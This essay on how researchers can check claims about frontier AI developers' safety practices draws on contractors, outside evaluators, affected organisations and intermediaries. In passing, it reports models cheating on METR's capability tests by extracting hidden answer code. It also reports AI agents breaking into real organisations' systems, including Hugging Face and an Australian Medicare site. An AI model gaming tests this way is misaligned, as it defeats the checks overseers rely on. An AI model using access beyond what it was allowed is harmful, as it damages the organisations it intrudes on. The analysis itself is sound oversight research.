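In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request, quoted in Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of signatures on 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By September, the total had passed 1,300, according to Fortune (2026).

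The letter has about ten times as many signatories as Anthropic's survey had participants, but it can't be treated as a poll of staff. Nobody knows how many employees saw it and decided not to sign, and there was no way to sign against it. The list has 533 people from Anthropic and 191 from Google, which doesn't show that a larger share of Anthropic's staff agreed, because the companies differ in size and the letter may have spread more widely in one than in the other.

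Signing was also less risky than one might think. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI put out a statement supporting work on such tools. Some people may even have signed because their boss had. Yet almost a quarter of the signers withheld their names, perhaps because they were worried about future employers or attention from strangers.

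Most importantly, the letter is about what governments should do. Readers can't tell from a signature whether the signer's company tests its models before staff use them, and some signers, including a recruiter and a salesperson for public-sector customers, would have no way of knowing. Even a signer's opinions are hard to infer. Coxon signed in July, but nobody could have predicted from his signature what he would say about his employer in September.

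The letter shows that hundreds of employees were willing to support this request in public. It also gives researchers the names and employers of 867 signatories. Because these people have already taken a position, researchers should also invite colleagues from the same teams who did not sign. If both groups give the same date for the same event, their views on pacing are probably not distorting that answer.

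## Contractors, suppliers and outside evaluators

Some of the people who know most about a frontier developer's models work for other organisations. They label training data, run services the developer has bought, or test models before release. They have less reason than employees to care about the developer's share price, but many hope for another contract. They also mostly know only the work their contract covers.

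### Data workers and red-teamers

A data worker might spend a week comparing pairs of answers and marking the safer one. She can tell a researcher what her instructions said, how many pairs she had to finish per hour and whether the material upset her. But she usually can't say what the developer did with her work, such as whether it trained a model on her marks or threw them away because they disagreed with a colleague's.

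A contractor may not know which developer she worked for, because contractors often work through a vendor. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, records that OpenAI does not disclose its main sources of new human-generated data or the instructions it gives them. Even a more open company might not name the vendor, since the index's sample answer mentions only "an external vendor, A".

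Searches in October 2026 found no survey of data workers from 2025 or 2026 that tied its answers to a named frontier developer. Anyone who runs one should be careful with respondents' guesses about the client. For example, imagine that 20% of the people who label data for developer A have to read distressing material without breaks, compared with 60% of those who work for its rivals. If 30% of the respondents who name A work for a rival, the survey's figure for A will be 32% instead of 20% (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60%). It is safer to ask respondents how they know who the client is, and to count them towards a developer's results only if they saw its name in a contract or in their instructions. The other answers are still good evidence about the vendor, which probably sets the pay and hours.

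A vendor could send the survey to all its workers, but then it would know who had received it. Unions and online forums can reach workers without the vendor's help, though they probably attract people with complaints. A researcher who uses both routes and reports them separately can at least see how much the answers differ.

Contracted red-teamers, whom developers pay to provoke harmful outputs, know more about the model but may have seen only an early version. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 of them from 29 countries, according to its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Over several months, they had access to snapshots from different stages of training and safety work. Two red-teamers could contradict each other because they tested different snapshots, so researchers should ask each of them which version they tested and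 when.

Developers sometimes already have survey data from outside evaluators. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how biology experts tried their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests, then scored how useful its guidance would be to an expert and to a novice. A researcher could ask OpenAI for the questions and the spread of scores, which would be more reliable than the experts' memories a year later.

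### Suppliers

A supplier knows when it delivered a service and usually has invoices to prove it. If an outside firm runs a developer's whistleblowing hotline, for example, it can say how many reports it passed on in June, but not whether anyone at the developer read them. The developer should also have a count of the reports it received, and comparing the two counts is a good check because each side keeps its own records.

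Suppliers may not answer for fear of losing the contract, and whistleblowing policies offer them limited protection. In the Future of Life Institute's survey question on these policies, the option for suppliers covers only those "with access to company systems". A data worker who uses only her vendor's software may not fit that description. Even if she does, the developer's policy might not stop the vendor from giving her less work.

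### What evaluators see

Outside evaluators can say first-hand which version of a model they tested, what access they had and for how long. The Future of Life Institute asked the developers instead. OpenAI and Meta said at least one evaluator had used a helpful-only model. Google DeepMind said its testers had used Gemini 3.1 Pro with the safety filters relevant to their field switched off. OpenAI and one other company said the longest period of access was more than two weeks.

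These answers describe the best treatment that any evaluator got. OpenAI's answers would still be true if one tester had the helpful-only model for two days and another had the ordinary version for three weeks. A researcher would have to ask about each evaluator separately to find out whether any of them had both good access and enough time.

It also matters which version outside evaluators tested. OpenAI told the institute that outside assessors had received early versions of GPT-5.5 as well as the final release candidates. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could not properly run the tests needed to verify the final configuration of the safeguards. Both accounts can be true, because a developer can keep changing the safeguards after finishing the model. Developers may also use test results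 for one product to judge the safety of another that no outsider tested. In the GPT-5.5 system card (its main safety document for the model), OpenAI (2026) generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power per answer.

Respondents who report first-hand results also have to explain how they counted them. METR (2026) ran tests to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, above 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it discarded those attempts. METR considers none of these figures robust. A survey that asked for "the result" and printed only one of these figures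 would mislead its readers.

In the same report, METR praised OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use, which had revealed incidents. But METR knew about those incidents because OpenAI had shared them, so on this point it was an informed intermediary. It had no way of knowing about incidents that OpenAI had missed or withheld.

### Money, governance and repeat business

The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had commissioned tests from "independent" organisations, by which it meant those with "no financial/governance ties" to the company. It then asked how independent each evaluator was. OpenAI replied by listing the evaluators that lacked each of three kinds of tie:

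| Evaluators OpenAI named | No financial ties | No governance ties | No material commercial dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI, UK AISI, METR | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| FAR.AI, Gray Swan | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Only the evaluators in the first row clearly meet the institute's definition. OpenAI says one of them, METR, did not directly evaluate GPT-5.5, which leaves two government bodies. Google DeepMind said it checks its testers' independence but pays them for their work, so those it paid don't meet the definition. Yet both companies answered "yes" to the question about independent tests. A reader who saw only that answer would think the testers had fewer ties to the companies than the companies report.

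One good reason to pay evaluators is that otherwise only those with donors or government backing could afford to test. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. Google DeepMind gives a similar assurance.

Neither assurance protects an evaluator's next contract. Suppose an evaluator has a contract worth $500,000 a year and thinks that a critical survey answer would raise the chance of losing it by 10 percentage points. The expected cost of the answer is $50,000 in the first year alone, and the survey pays nothing. The evaluator may therefore soften its answer or ignore the survey even if nobody threatens it.

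An evaluator that takes no money can still depend on developers for access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments, but that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. A company that disliked METR's survey answers could leave it out of the next round of tests. METR has still criticised a developer: METR (2026) reviewed a section on the danger of models automating AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But a firm that depends on fees from developers has more to lose than METR does, so I wouldn't assume it would be as frank.

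There are also very few evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, appears in the answers of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It is an unusually valuable respondent because it can compare the access it got from all three. But its answers would be almost impossible to anonymise, since anyone who read that "an evaluator used by all three companies" had too little time would know which one it was. Sometimes a survey team can't find out who the evaluators are. In July 2025, one company told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside organisations had received its model for evaluation but that it preferred not to name them.

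### Answers that need the client's approval

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish freely about a model after its release if they tested the released version. They need OpenAI's approval to publish findings from before release. OpenAI also has the final say over what appears in its system cards, although it lets evaluators check the facts in any summary of their work. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded much the same terms in its previous edition. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind reported only that it writes its own summary of the evaluators' findings and decides what goes into it.

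Contract terms that restrict what an evaluator publishes can also apply to its survey answers. In contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, the evaluator (the "Supplier") may use its work for research only if OpenAI approves in writing before "any publication or disclosure". A survey reply is presumably a disclosure, and if OpenAI has to approve it, the researcher may get something close to a second official response from OpenAI under the evaluator's name. The excerpts also make the contract's terms confidential, so an evaluator might be unable to explain why it can't answer.

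In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. If that clause is common, evaluators may be able to say more about a test from the summer of 2024 than about one from last month. Answers about older tests are of limited use for judging current practice, but a researcher could compare them with what the developer said about the same tests at the time.

METR says that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In its answer to the institute, OpenAI quotes METR's assurance that a review had not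 changed METR's conclusions, but doesn't mention a right to block them.

A list of the cuts is more useful than a general assurance. Sato, who works at METR, gave such a list in an online comment about a report that OpenAI had reviewed. The cuts included some longer extracts from a model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of them affected the conclusions or tone. Other evaluators could give a survey a similar list, unless their contracts forbid it.

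Some limits come from the evaluator's own rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, under a policy that covers its funding, its relationships with developers and its access to unreleased models. At the strictest level, only some staff are allowed to know the information. A tester's colleague might therefore say in good faith, but wrongly, that METR had no access to a model.

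### Why METR did not test GPT-5.5

Researchers can ask both the developer and the evaluator about access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had received early access to GPT-5.5 but "chose not to directly evaluate" it. OpenAI said the reasons were limited capacity and a broader pilot the two organizations were already working on, a longer-term assessment of risks from automated AI research and loss of control.

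METR's account has to come from several sources, including its list of evaluations, its report on GPT-5.6 Sol and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new measurements. The table splits OpenAI's answer into separate claims.

| OpenAI's claim | What METR has published there | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR did not directly evaluate GPT-5.5 | No GPT-5.5 entry in the list of evaluations; GPT-5.5 named among models without a time horizon | Agrees |
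| A broader pilot was under way | A reference to OpenAI's updated answers to a pilot questionnaire on risk | Agrees that there was a pilot |
| METR lacked capacity | A general statement that limited capacity makes it skip some models | Fits, but isn't about GPT-5.5 |
| The decision was METR's | Nothing | Unconfirmed |
| METR had early access | Nothing | Unconfirmed |

Nothing in METR's publications contradicts OpenAI, but who was responsible for the gap depends on the two unconfirmed claims. METR's list would look the same if OpenAI had offered it access too late for a proper test. METR says a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks. OpenAI gave at least one evaluator more than two weeks, so lack of time isn't an obvious explanation, though METR may have had less. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol about two months later, so the pilot did not rule out direct tests in general.

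Researchers should not take METR's silence as agreement, because METR may not be free to correct a client's account. A researcher could ask METR when it first had access to GPT-5.5 and who decided against a direct evaluation. If METR can't answer, the report should present the explanation as OpenAI's and leave the last two rows unconfirmed.

### When client and supplier both want to avoid blame

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests involving Irregular, a testing firm. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Meta then confirmed another such case to Fortune (2026), and Google later confirmed that Gemini had done much the same in May (Willison, 2026).

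The companies described the cause differently. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Anthropic at first said many factors had contributed and that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) placed the misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment", and its summary of the incidents did not repeat the statement about responsibility. OpenAI (2026) also traced the internet access to the test environment, but announced a review of its own approach to outside testing, including how it handles requests for lowered safeguards.

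These statements are consistent, since a company can take charge of the fixes and still say that the mistake happened elsewhere. But if a survey included the question "who was responsible?", each side's interests would shape its answer. A developer looks better if its supplier made the mistake, while the supplier benefits if the developer approved the setup or should have noticed the problem. However, the supplier may also accept more blame than it deserves so that it can keep several of the world's largest AI companies as clients.

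Several companies blame the same misconfiguration, but their accounts do not amount to several independent confirmations, because OpenAI says part of its account is based on Irregular's investigation, and PBS reports that Anthropic conducted its review with Irregular. Anthropic also read its own test transcripts, so it is a better source on what its models did than on how the network was set up.

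Dates are more informative than answers about blame. Anthropic says it identified its incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular on 27 July, and OpenAI says Irregular notified it on 29 July. Irregular may have checked other clients' tests because of Anthropic's message, although the dates alone don't prove it. Anthropic's earliest cases were from April, so apparently nobody noticed them for about three months. Asking who was to blame would not reveal that delay, which raises questions about monitoring for both client and supplier.

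UK AISI, a government evaluator, was more open about a possible mistake of its own in a separate incident. It deliberately gave models internet access during a test, and some of them acted outside the test's limits. OpenAI reports that UK AISI said a possible cause was that it hadn't told the models how they could use the internet. UK AISI doesn't depend on developers for income, which may have made this easier to admit, but one case is weak evidence that public bodies are more open than companies.

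### Questions each group can answer well

A researcher can avoid many of these problems by asking people only about their own part of the work. The last row of the table is for both sides of a contract, and each should answer before seeing the other's reply.

| Respondent | Questions to ask | What to ask the developer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Data workers | How many items did you have to finish per hour on your last full day? What did your instructions tell you to do if the material distressed you? Where did you see the client's name? | Did you train a model on this work? |
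| Contracted red-teamers | Which version did you attack, and on what dates? To whom did you report your most serious finding? | What did you change because of it, and did anyone repeat the attack on the released version? |
| Suppliers | When did you last deliver this service, and which record shows it? | What did you do with what you received? |
| Outside evaluators | What access did you have, to which version, and from what date to what date? What did you remove after the developer's review? What share of last year's income came from this developer? | When did many of your own teams get the model? |
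| Evaluator and developer, separately | Who checked that the test environment was isolated, and on what date? Who first read the logs? | – |

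## Affected users and organisations

Most people and organisations that a model has harmed have no contract to lose and have signed no confidentiality agreement, so they can speak more freely than data workers or outside evaluators. But they mostly know what the model did to them, and very little about what the developer did before or after the harm.

### One outcome, several practices

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together and gets a dangerous answer. She reports it through the app and hears nothing. Three weeks later, she asks again and the chatbot refuses to answer. Each of her three observations is consistent with very different conduct by the developer:

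| What she saw | What the developer may have done |
|---|---|
| A harmful answer | Never tested such questions; tested them but missed this one; found the fault and released the model anyway |
| No reply to her report | Left the report unread; read it and rejected it; fixed the fault without writing back |
| A refusal three weeks later | Acted on her report; released an update planned months before; changed nothing, since chatbots can answer the same question differently each time |

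Her experience is weak evidence that nobody reads the reports. If a developer reads every report and sends a personal reply to 20% of them, 80% of the people who report still get no personal reply, compared with 100% at a developer that reads none. Her experience is therefore only 1.25 times as likely at the second developer. A researcher who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should now put the chance that nobody reads the reports at 56%. A thousand more users with the same experience would add nothing if the developer has a rule against personal replies.

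Even a technically skilled organisation may not be able to tell which model affected it. In July 2026, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and knew that AI agents had broken into its systems. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not know which model the agents ran on. The disclosure mentioned two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and a freely downloadable model without restrictions, but neither was right. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents ran on its own models, which it had deliberately made less likely to refuse hacking tasks for internal testing.

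### Questions that users can answer

"Does the company take reports of harm seriously?" asks users about something they can't see. A better questionnaire keeps to one event and what the user did about it:

1. On what date did you get the answer that concerned you?
2. Where were you using the chatbot (the developer's own app or website, or another company's product), and what model name did you see, if any?
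3. Did you report the answer? If so, on what date, and to whom?
4. What did you get back, and when? (Nothing, an automatic message, a message about my case, can't tell.)
5. Have you asked the same question since? If so, on what date, and what happened?

The date matters because a developer can change the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name. If the user doesn't know which version they used, the researcher may be able to work it out from the date. The second question is needed because many companies build products on a frontier developer's model, and a complaint made inside such a product may never reach the developer. Without that question, the researcher could wrongly blame the developer for ignoring the complaint.

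Unlike most engineers, users can often check their answers, because the conversation may still be in their chat history and the developer's reply in their inbox. The questionnaire should ask them to look, and to copy the date and any reference number, but not to paste in the conversation, which may be about their health. With the reference number and the user's permission, the researcher can ask the developer which staff read the user's report and what they did about it.

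Answering safety reports is one practice where the outcome is nearly the same as the conduct. If a developer promises to answer every report within 14 days, the users who sent reports know better than anyone whether an answer arrived, but they can't tell whether anyone considered the report before answering.

### Finding people whom something rare has happened to

Researchers can look for harmed users in a developer's complaint file, but it includes only those who noticed the harm, knew where to report it and did so. Suppose product A harms 1,000 people and product B harms 4,000. A has a report button beside every answer, and 20% of those harmed use it. B has a form in its help pages, and 3% of those harmed find and use it. A then receives 200 complaints and B only 120, so A looks worse even though it harmed fewer people. If B added a button, its complaints would rise even if it harmed nobody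 new.

Complaint files are much better evidence of how a developer handles complaints, because people who never complained don't matter for that purpose. A researcher could draw 100 complaints at random and find out what followed each one. The researcher has to draw the sample, since a developer could choose complaints it had handled well.

To find out how common a harm is, a researcher needs a sample of the general population, and serious harms may be too rare for an ordinary survey. Suppose an event befalls 1 user in 2,000 and the researcher wants 50 cases. She needs answers from

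50 ÷ (1/2,000) = 100,000 users.

Even that number gives 50 cases only on average, and about half of all such surveys would find fewer. For a 95% chance of at least 50, she needs about 124,000 users. If one in ten of those she invites takes part, she has to send 1.24 million invitations. And 50 cases is a modest aim. If half of the 50 say they got a reply, the margin of error on that half is about 14 percentage points either way. (Household surveys can measure petty corruption with far fewer people because officials ask so many of them for bribes.)

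Careless answers distort survey results more when the event is rare. If one person in 1,000 ticks "yes" by mistake, 100,000 respondents produce about 100 false cases as well as the 50 real ones, so two thirds of the reported victims weren't harmed. Asking for a date, a product and a reply removes many of the false cases, because someone who ticked the wrong box has nothing to enter, but it won't stop a person who invents a story.

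It would be cheaper to survey a group in which the event is more common. If it happens to 1 in 200 daily AI users, a survey of 10,000 of them would find 50 cases, and a polling company that already knows which members of its panel are daily users could invite only them. The results would apply only to daily users, and would also leave out people harmed by a product they have never used, such as someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image.

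### What 51,993 answers can measure

Some surveys about AI are very large. For the first round of its Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States. The polling company YouGov collected the answers from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025, with quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity in each state. Anthropic weighted the results to match the population. The national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points.

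The published results are mainly about what people hope, fear and want. Of those surveyed, 64% worry about job loss from AI, and 71% think the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI. Only 15% trust AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts. None of these figures measures what developers do. The 15% could stay the same even if every developer doubled its safety testing next month, because hardly anyone in the sample would know. The trust question is also about AI companies in general, so the answers can't show which companies are careful.

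Fear isn't a good guide to people's own experience either. Anthropic asked people whether they worried about becoming mentally dependent on AI and how much disruption they would feel if it became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried expected significant disruption, but so did about a third of those who didn't. Similarly, 70% of people who don't use AI at all fear job losses, against 54% of those who use it at work every day. A rise in reported fear next year wouldn't necessarily mean that more people had come to harm.

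A sample of this size is in principle large enough for some questions about events. If a harm affects 1 person in 2,000, the sample would contain about 26 cases, though chance would typically vary the number between 16 and 36. That is enough to estimate roughly how common the harm is, but not to compare developers. The largest state sample, New York's 1,902 people, would contain about one case.

Anthropic sponsored the survey and is one of the companies covered by the trust question. It published an unflattering answer to that question, which is some reassurance that it didn't hold back bad news. But a sponsor also chooses what to ask. Anthropic presents the findings alongside its own policy proposals, including mandatory independent safety testing, and strong public support for regulation strengthens the case for them. An outside sponsor might also have asked what happened the last time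 a user reported a harmful answer.

### Who knew first at Hugging Face and in Australia

Organisations usually keep better records than individual users, and some have security staff who watch for intruders. Two cases from 2026 show how much organisations' knowledge can still vary.

Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it that week or shortly after and made it public on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alert at OpenAI followed on 19 July. The company found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and announced this on 21 July. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone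 rogue* reports that Hugging Face learned who was responsible only in the week of that announcement.

OpenAI's first statement could mislead a survey team that didn't ask for dates. It says that OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally, and that Hugging Face had already begun to contain it when the two teams made contact. If a questionnaire asked both companies "Did your own staff detect the incident?", both could answer "yes". But OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face's public announcement. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, even after the alert, OpenAI recognised the connection to the Hugging Face incident only when it contacted Hugging Face about credentials exposed during OpenAI's own investigation.

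OpenAI knew before Services Australia that an OpenAI agent had got into non-public parts of the agency's website of statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent got in early on 19 June. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI began reviewing its agents' earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the Medicare access by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after its security team documented it.

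The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security team saw it the following afternoon. The team confirmed on 15 September that the site had a vulnerability. The Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, so a survey of "the Australian government" on 14 September would have got different answers from the security team and the Prime Minister's staff. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying, when he announced the breach on 24 September, that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had not detected the agent. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted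 that it should have handled its response better.

The table shows what each organisation apparently knew on four dates, and so what it could have told a survey.

| Date | Hugging Face, about its breach | OpenAI, about that breach | Services Australia, about its website | OpenAI, about that website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Knew, but not whose agents | Knew, but not that the agents were its own | Did not know | Probably did not know |
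| 22 July | Knew | Knew | Did not know | Probably did not know |
| 20 August | Knew | Knew | Did not know | Knew |
| 16 September | Knew | Knew | Knew | Knew |

If asked on 22 July, Services Australia and OpenAI would probably both have said in good faith that they knew of no unauthorised access to the Medicare site, although it had happened a month earlier. By 20 August, the right question to OpenAI could have revealed the breach. Asking Services Australia again would still have been useless, because the agency did not hear of the breach for another three weeks.

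Affected users and organisations tend to know first when an event disturbs something they monitor. Hugging Face, for example, had a system that looked for unusual activity and combined the signals. When an event disturbs nothing they monitor, they may have no way of knowing about it until the developer tells them. Services Australia has a security centre that operates around the clock, yet apparently nothing alerted it in June. Individual users are even less likely to know. If a developer switched off a safety filter for a day, most users would notice nothing, so surveying even 100,000 of them wouldn't help.

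The researcher should therefore record a "no" from an affected organisation as "detected nothing", and ask whether its logs would have shown such an event and how far back they go. The researcher should ask the developer which outside organisations its models accessed without permission in June, when it found each case, and when and how it told each organisation. Each organisation on the list can then say when it first read the message. A developer that hasn't finished reviewing its records can't give a complete list, so the researcher should also ask how far the review has got and repeat the questions a few months later. OpenAI, for example, would have given different answers about June in July and in August.

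## Checking answers from informed intermediaries

Outsiders who talk to insiders or read their documents learn of some events that the affected organisations never detect. These informed intermediaries can repeat things that no employee would write in a survey. But each time someone passes a story on, they may leave out a date or a "probably".

Journalists mostly hear from people who have a reason to talk, and may hold documents they can't show anyone. Researchers who interview insiders can compare many accounts, but people who agree to an interview are rarely typical of their company. Staff at a government institute such as UK AISI know their own tests first-hand but depend on the developer for information about what happened before and after them. An auditor can say which records they compared with which standard, but the company may have chosen the records. Expert graders, who score companies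 for a published index, may never have spoken to an insider and may work entirely from a file someone else compiled.

As with insiders, single facts are easier to check than general verdicts.

### Seven steps for checking a claim

Suppose an intermediary says that developer A cut the last outside test of its model M from ten working days to four. The researcher can check this in seven steps:

1. Ask how the intermediary knows. A journalist won't name her source but can often say whether that person took part in the test.
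2. Trace the claim to its first source. Keep asking where each person heard it until someone was there or can name a document.
3. Mix in control questions, whose answers the researcher already has from documents.
4. Ask for details that could turn out to be wrong, such as the dates of the test and the version of M.
5. Look for a document or log, for example the evaluator's invoice or a record of when its access ended.
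6. Put the claim to the developer, with enough detail to allow a proper answer but not enough to reveal the source.
7. Compare the result with the intermediary's confidence. The researcher has to ask for this at the start ("How sure are you, from 0 to 100%?") and write it down, because people who turn out to be right tend to remember having been surer than they were.

Tracing a claim to its origin is worthwhile even when several good sources agree on it. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided which period they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says this period was 7 to 13 July, and The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says it was a single week. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, also gives 7 to 13 July in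 *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But according to a footnote in the full report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the period began on 26 June. The shorter period is probably a simplification, since nearly all the logs the team read were from 7 July or later, but anyone relying on the majority of these sources would have got the start date wrong.

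That date would make a good control question. People who have read the full report closely may know it, while people who have only followed the news will probably answer 7 July. Only some of the control questions should have answers that flatter the developer, so that the researcher can see whether an intermediary's mistakes tend to favor or disfavor the developer. The researcher can also ask about something that doesn't exist, such as an invented policy with a plausible name. If an intermediary describes the policy, the researcher should be wary of their other answers. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because someone can know every public document about a company without knowing what it did last week.

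The researcher should also check the developer's reply. If the developer denies the claim, the researcher should ask who looked into it and which records they checked. Silence doesn't confirm the claim, since a company may ignore true and false claims alike.

Stated confidence becomes useful once a researcher has checked several claims from the same person. If an intermediary was 90% sure of each of ten claims and only six were right, her next "90%" should count for a good deal less. (Ten claims are too few to say exactly how much less.)

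### Four experts who had two sources

Imagine that four experts all say that A cut the test from ten days to four. The researcher writes down how sure each of them is and then asks how they know:

| Expert | Confidence | How the expert knows | First source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 90% | An engineer at A told her | Engineer |
| Think-tank researcher | 80% | He read the journalist's article | Engineer |
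| Index grader | 85% | She read an evidence sheet that cites the article | Engineer |
| Government official | 70% | A tester at the outside evaluator told him | Tester |

Suppose the researcher gave the claim a 20% chance of being true before she heard from anyone, and each independent source is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Four independent sources would raise the chance to 95%, but two raise it only to 69%. If the engineer had heard the story from the tester, there would be only one independent source, and the chance would be 43%.

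The researcher therefore asks, through the journalist and the official, how the engineer and the tester know. The engineer saw the end of the test in his team's calendar, and the tester lost her access to M. These are separate observations, and both indicate that the test ran from 4 to 7 May, which is four working days.

A then replies that it stopped the test because the version it had supplied was faulty, and that the evaluator tested a corrected version from 18 to 25 May. The evaluator's invoice shows that a different tester worked six more days in that period. So the test lasted ten days after all, and all four experts were wrong, although the engineer and the first tester had accurately described what they saw. If the researcher had stopped after tracing the sources, she would have wrongly reported that two independent witnesses saw the test cut short.

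### What readers could check in the Gladstone report

In 2024, the US company Gladstone AI published a report on the dangers of advanced AI, which the US State Department had commissioned. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* reports that Gladstone's staff spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The report included excerpts from concerns that lab employees had shared privately, but didn't name the employees or their companies. One person said their lab had a lax approach to safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another worried that their lab could not contain an AGI, even though the lab thought one might arrive soon. According to the report, many technical staff also privately thought security at many labs was too weak to stop a skilled attacker from stealing valuable files.

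Readers could check who had paid for the report and compare its general claims with what the labs published about themselves. But they couldn't tell from the excerpts whether the first two concerns were about the same lab, or which models and months they referred to. "Many" technical staff could mean six people or sixty. The labs had little to refute because nobody had accused any of them by name. None of the four immediately answered TIME's request for comment.

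A person with "direct knowledge" of a lab's practices made one of the most serious claims, that the lab was gaming safety tests by adjusting its models to pass them. That person might have made the adjustments or only sat in a meeting about them. "Gaming" is also a judgement. If a lab trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then tests whether it does, colleagues could disagree about whether the lab is cheating or fixing a problem.

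Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told TIME that the project served as a clearing house for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. This selection of respondents does not show how common the concerns were, and the same is true of Palisade Research's video interviews.

Harris also said that many of these people expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they spoke publicly, which is a good reason to withhold names. Interviewers can still help readers count sources by giving each person and lab a fixed code, such as "person 7, lab B". They can also say how that person knew about the event and roughly when it took place. Each source should approve these details before publication. If a source refuses, the interviewers could let an outsider whom both sides trust read the notes and confirm how many separate people made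 a claim.

### Seven graders and one average

Seven experts graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. The institute publishes the reviewers' names but keeps their individual grades confidential. Not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each of the six domains, then averages the six results.

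Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much the reviewers agreed. If four people grade a domain, a score of 2.0 could mean that all four gave a C, or that two gave an A and two an F. Because reviewers set their own weights, two who both give a C may have different reasons.

A small disagreement between reviewers can change a company's overall grade. OpenAI's fell from a C+ to a C in 2026, with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If four reviewers graded each domain, one of them could have kept OpenAI at a C+ by grading it a single step higher in two domains, for instance with a B instead of a B−, which would have raised its score by 0.025. Trager was new to the panel that year. Without the individual grades, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's practices got worse or a new reviewer was slightly stricter than the others.

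Even perfect agreement among the reviewers would do little to confirm the facts, because they all worked from the same evidence sheets. If a sheet wrongly recorded that a company had tested its model, seven experts could repeat the mistake. The index also shares evidence with other ratings. For its domain on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used indicators and underlying evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of these frameworks. If the two organisations rate a framework similarly, that is partly because they looked at the same material.

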